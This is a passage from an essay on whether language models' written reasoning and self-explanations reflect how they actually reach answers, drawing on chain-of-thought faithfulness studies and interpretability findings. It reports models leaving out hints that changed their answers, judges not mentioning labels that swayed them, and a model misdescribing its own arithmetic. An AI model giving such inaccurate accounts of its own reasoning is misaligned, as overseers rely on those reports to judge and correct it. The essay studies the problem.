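A text's meaning in English may not be what made it useful to the model that wrote it. The engineer reading A's notes could therefore understand every sentence correctly and still be wrong in her natural assumption that the written steps led to the conclusion.

*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) shows how loosely a model's written steps can be related to its answer. The researchers trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces of the steps that a standard search program takes. Each step had an exact meaning, so another program could check whether it was valid. Models trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right solution after writing an invalid trace. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases did better on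 unfamiliar kinds of maze.

Someone who knew the search program would read such a trace as a record of places considered and rejected, but it could hardly be that if it concerned a different maze. The extra tokens may have given the model more steps in which to compute, or training may have turned them into a code that the search program's rules don't capture. Either way, the result shows that a trace can help the model that writes it for reasons other than what the trace appears to say. These were small models using an artificial notation, so the result doesn't show that large models ignore the English in their reasoning.

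Researchers can test whether a model relies on its English reasoning trace by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this by, for example, inserting mistakes, and found that models relied heavily on their traces for some tasks and mostly ignored them for others. Even a trace that a model relies on may be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Similarly, some LLM judges don't mention a label that influenced their verdicts.

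Models can also misdescribe a calculation that they got right. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features approximated the sum while another determined that its last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Presumably the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to add separately, through training that required correct sums.

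The model's explanation for "bread" has the same weakness. Before the injection, the word was an accident, and afterwards the model offered a reason for it. The real cause was the researcher's vector, which the model had no way to learn about from the conversation. In these cases, someone who could inspect the hidden states was a better authority on why the model wrote what it did than the model was.

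This matters if B uses A's notes to judge how reliable A's conclusion is. Suppose A writes that it checked the file sizes and that the old copy is therefore intact. B may correctly read this as saying that A compared sizes, even though A's conclusion actually depended on the word "good" in a file name. B would then understand the sentence but misunderstand how A reached its conclusion. Having the same weights as A would help only if B also had the prompt, and even then B might repeat A's mistaken account of its own reasoning.

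### Whether the model intended what it wrote

G. and Lindsey found that chat models often settle on a topic before writing their first word. They ran each of eight open requests, such as one about a food, 50 times. The chat version of Llama chose the same topic far more often than the version trained only to predict text. When the researchers made the chat version start on a different topic, its predictions for the rest of the answer were less certain. Together with the detected prefills, these results suggest that some state formed before the answer influences what the model writes and later helps it judge whether the words were its own. The repetition alone would show only that the model tends to choose certain topics.

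That comes fairly close to an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it, a link between an inner representation and the words that it explains. The state is a prediction of what comes next, but when the model is writing, the sampling program draws the next word from that prediction, so the prediction helps to bring about what it predicts. Models also compute such predictions while reading other people's text, where they don't affect the next word and are clearly not intentions. The same hidden state could therefore be a mere expectation while a model reads and something more like an intention while it writes, depending on what the surrounding software does with it.

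If this is an intention, it is a limited one, about which word to say or which topic to discuss. None of these experiments tests whether a model aims to get anything across to an audience, which a communicative intention requires. To test this more directly, researchers could alter A's belief that the backup failed, or whatever state plays that role, before A writes its entry. They could then check whether A disowns an accurate report that someone has put in its log. They could also check whether A changes what it writes when it learns that its reader already knows about the failure. Positive results on both checks would be much better evidence that A writes to inform someone.

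If understanding depends on what a model computes from a text, the equivalence of writing and re-reading means that a model either understands a sentence both when writing it and when reading it back, or understands it neither time. This holds when the sentence comes at the same point, after the same words. Searle would say that the model understood it neither time, while someone who thinks that models understand could say either.

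A and B can still differ, but only because their weights or contexts differ, or because of what each computes after the sentence. In the log example, A mostly has the better context, because it had the error message and the list of files. B would have the advantage if its context also included the fact that Monday's copy had since become corrupted. If somebody had inserted the words "do not" into A's entry, A's earlier states might have been leading towards an instruction to delete the copy, and A would have read the inserted words as input, just as B did.
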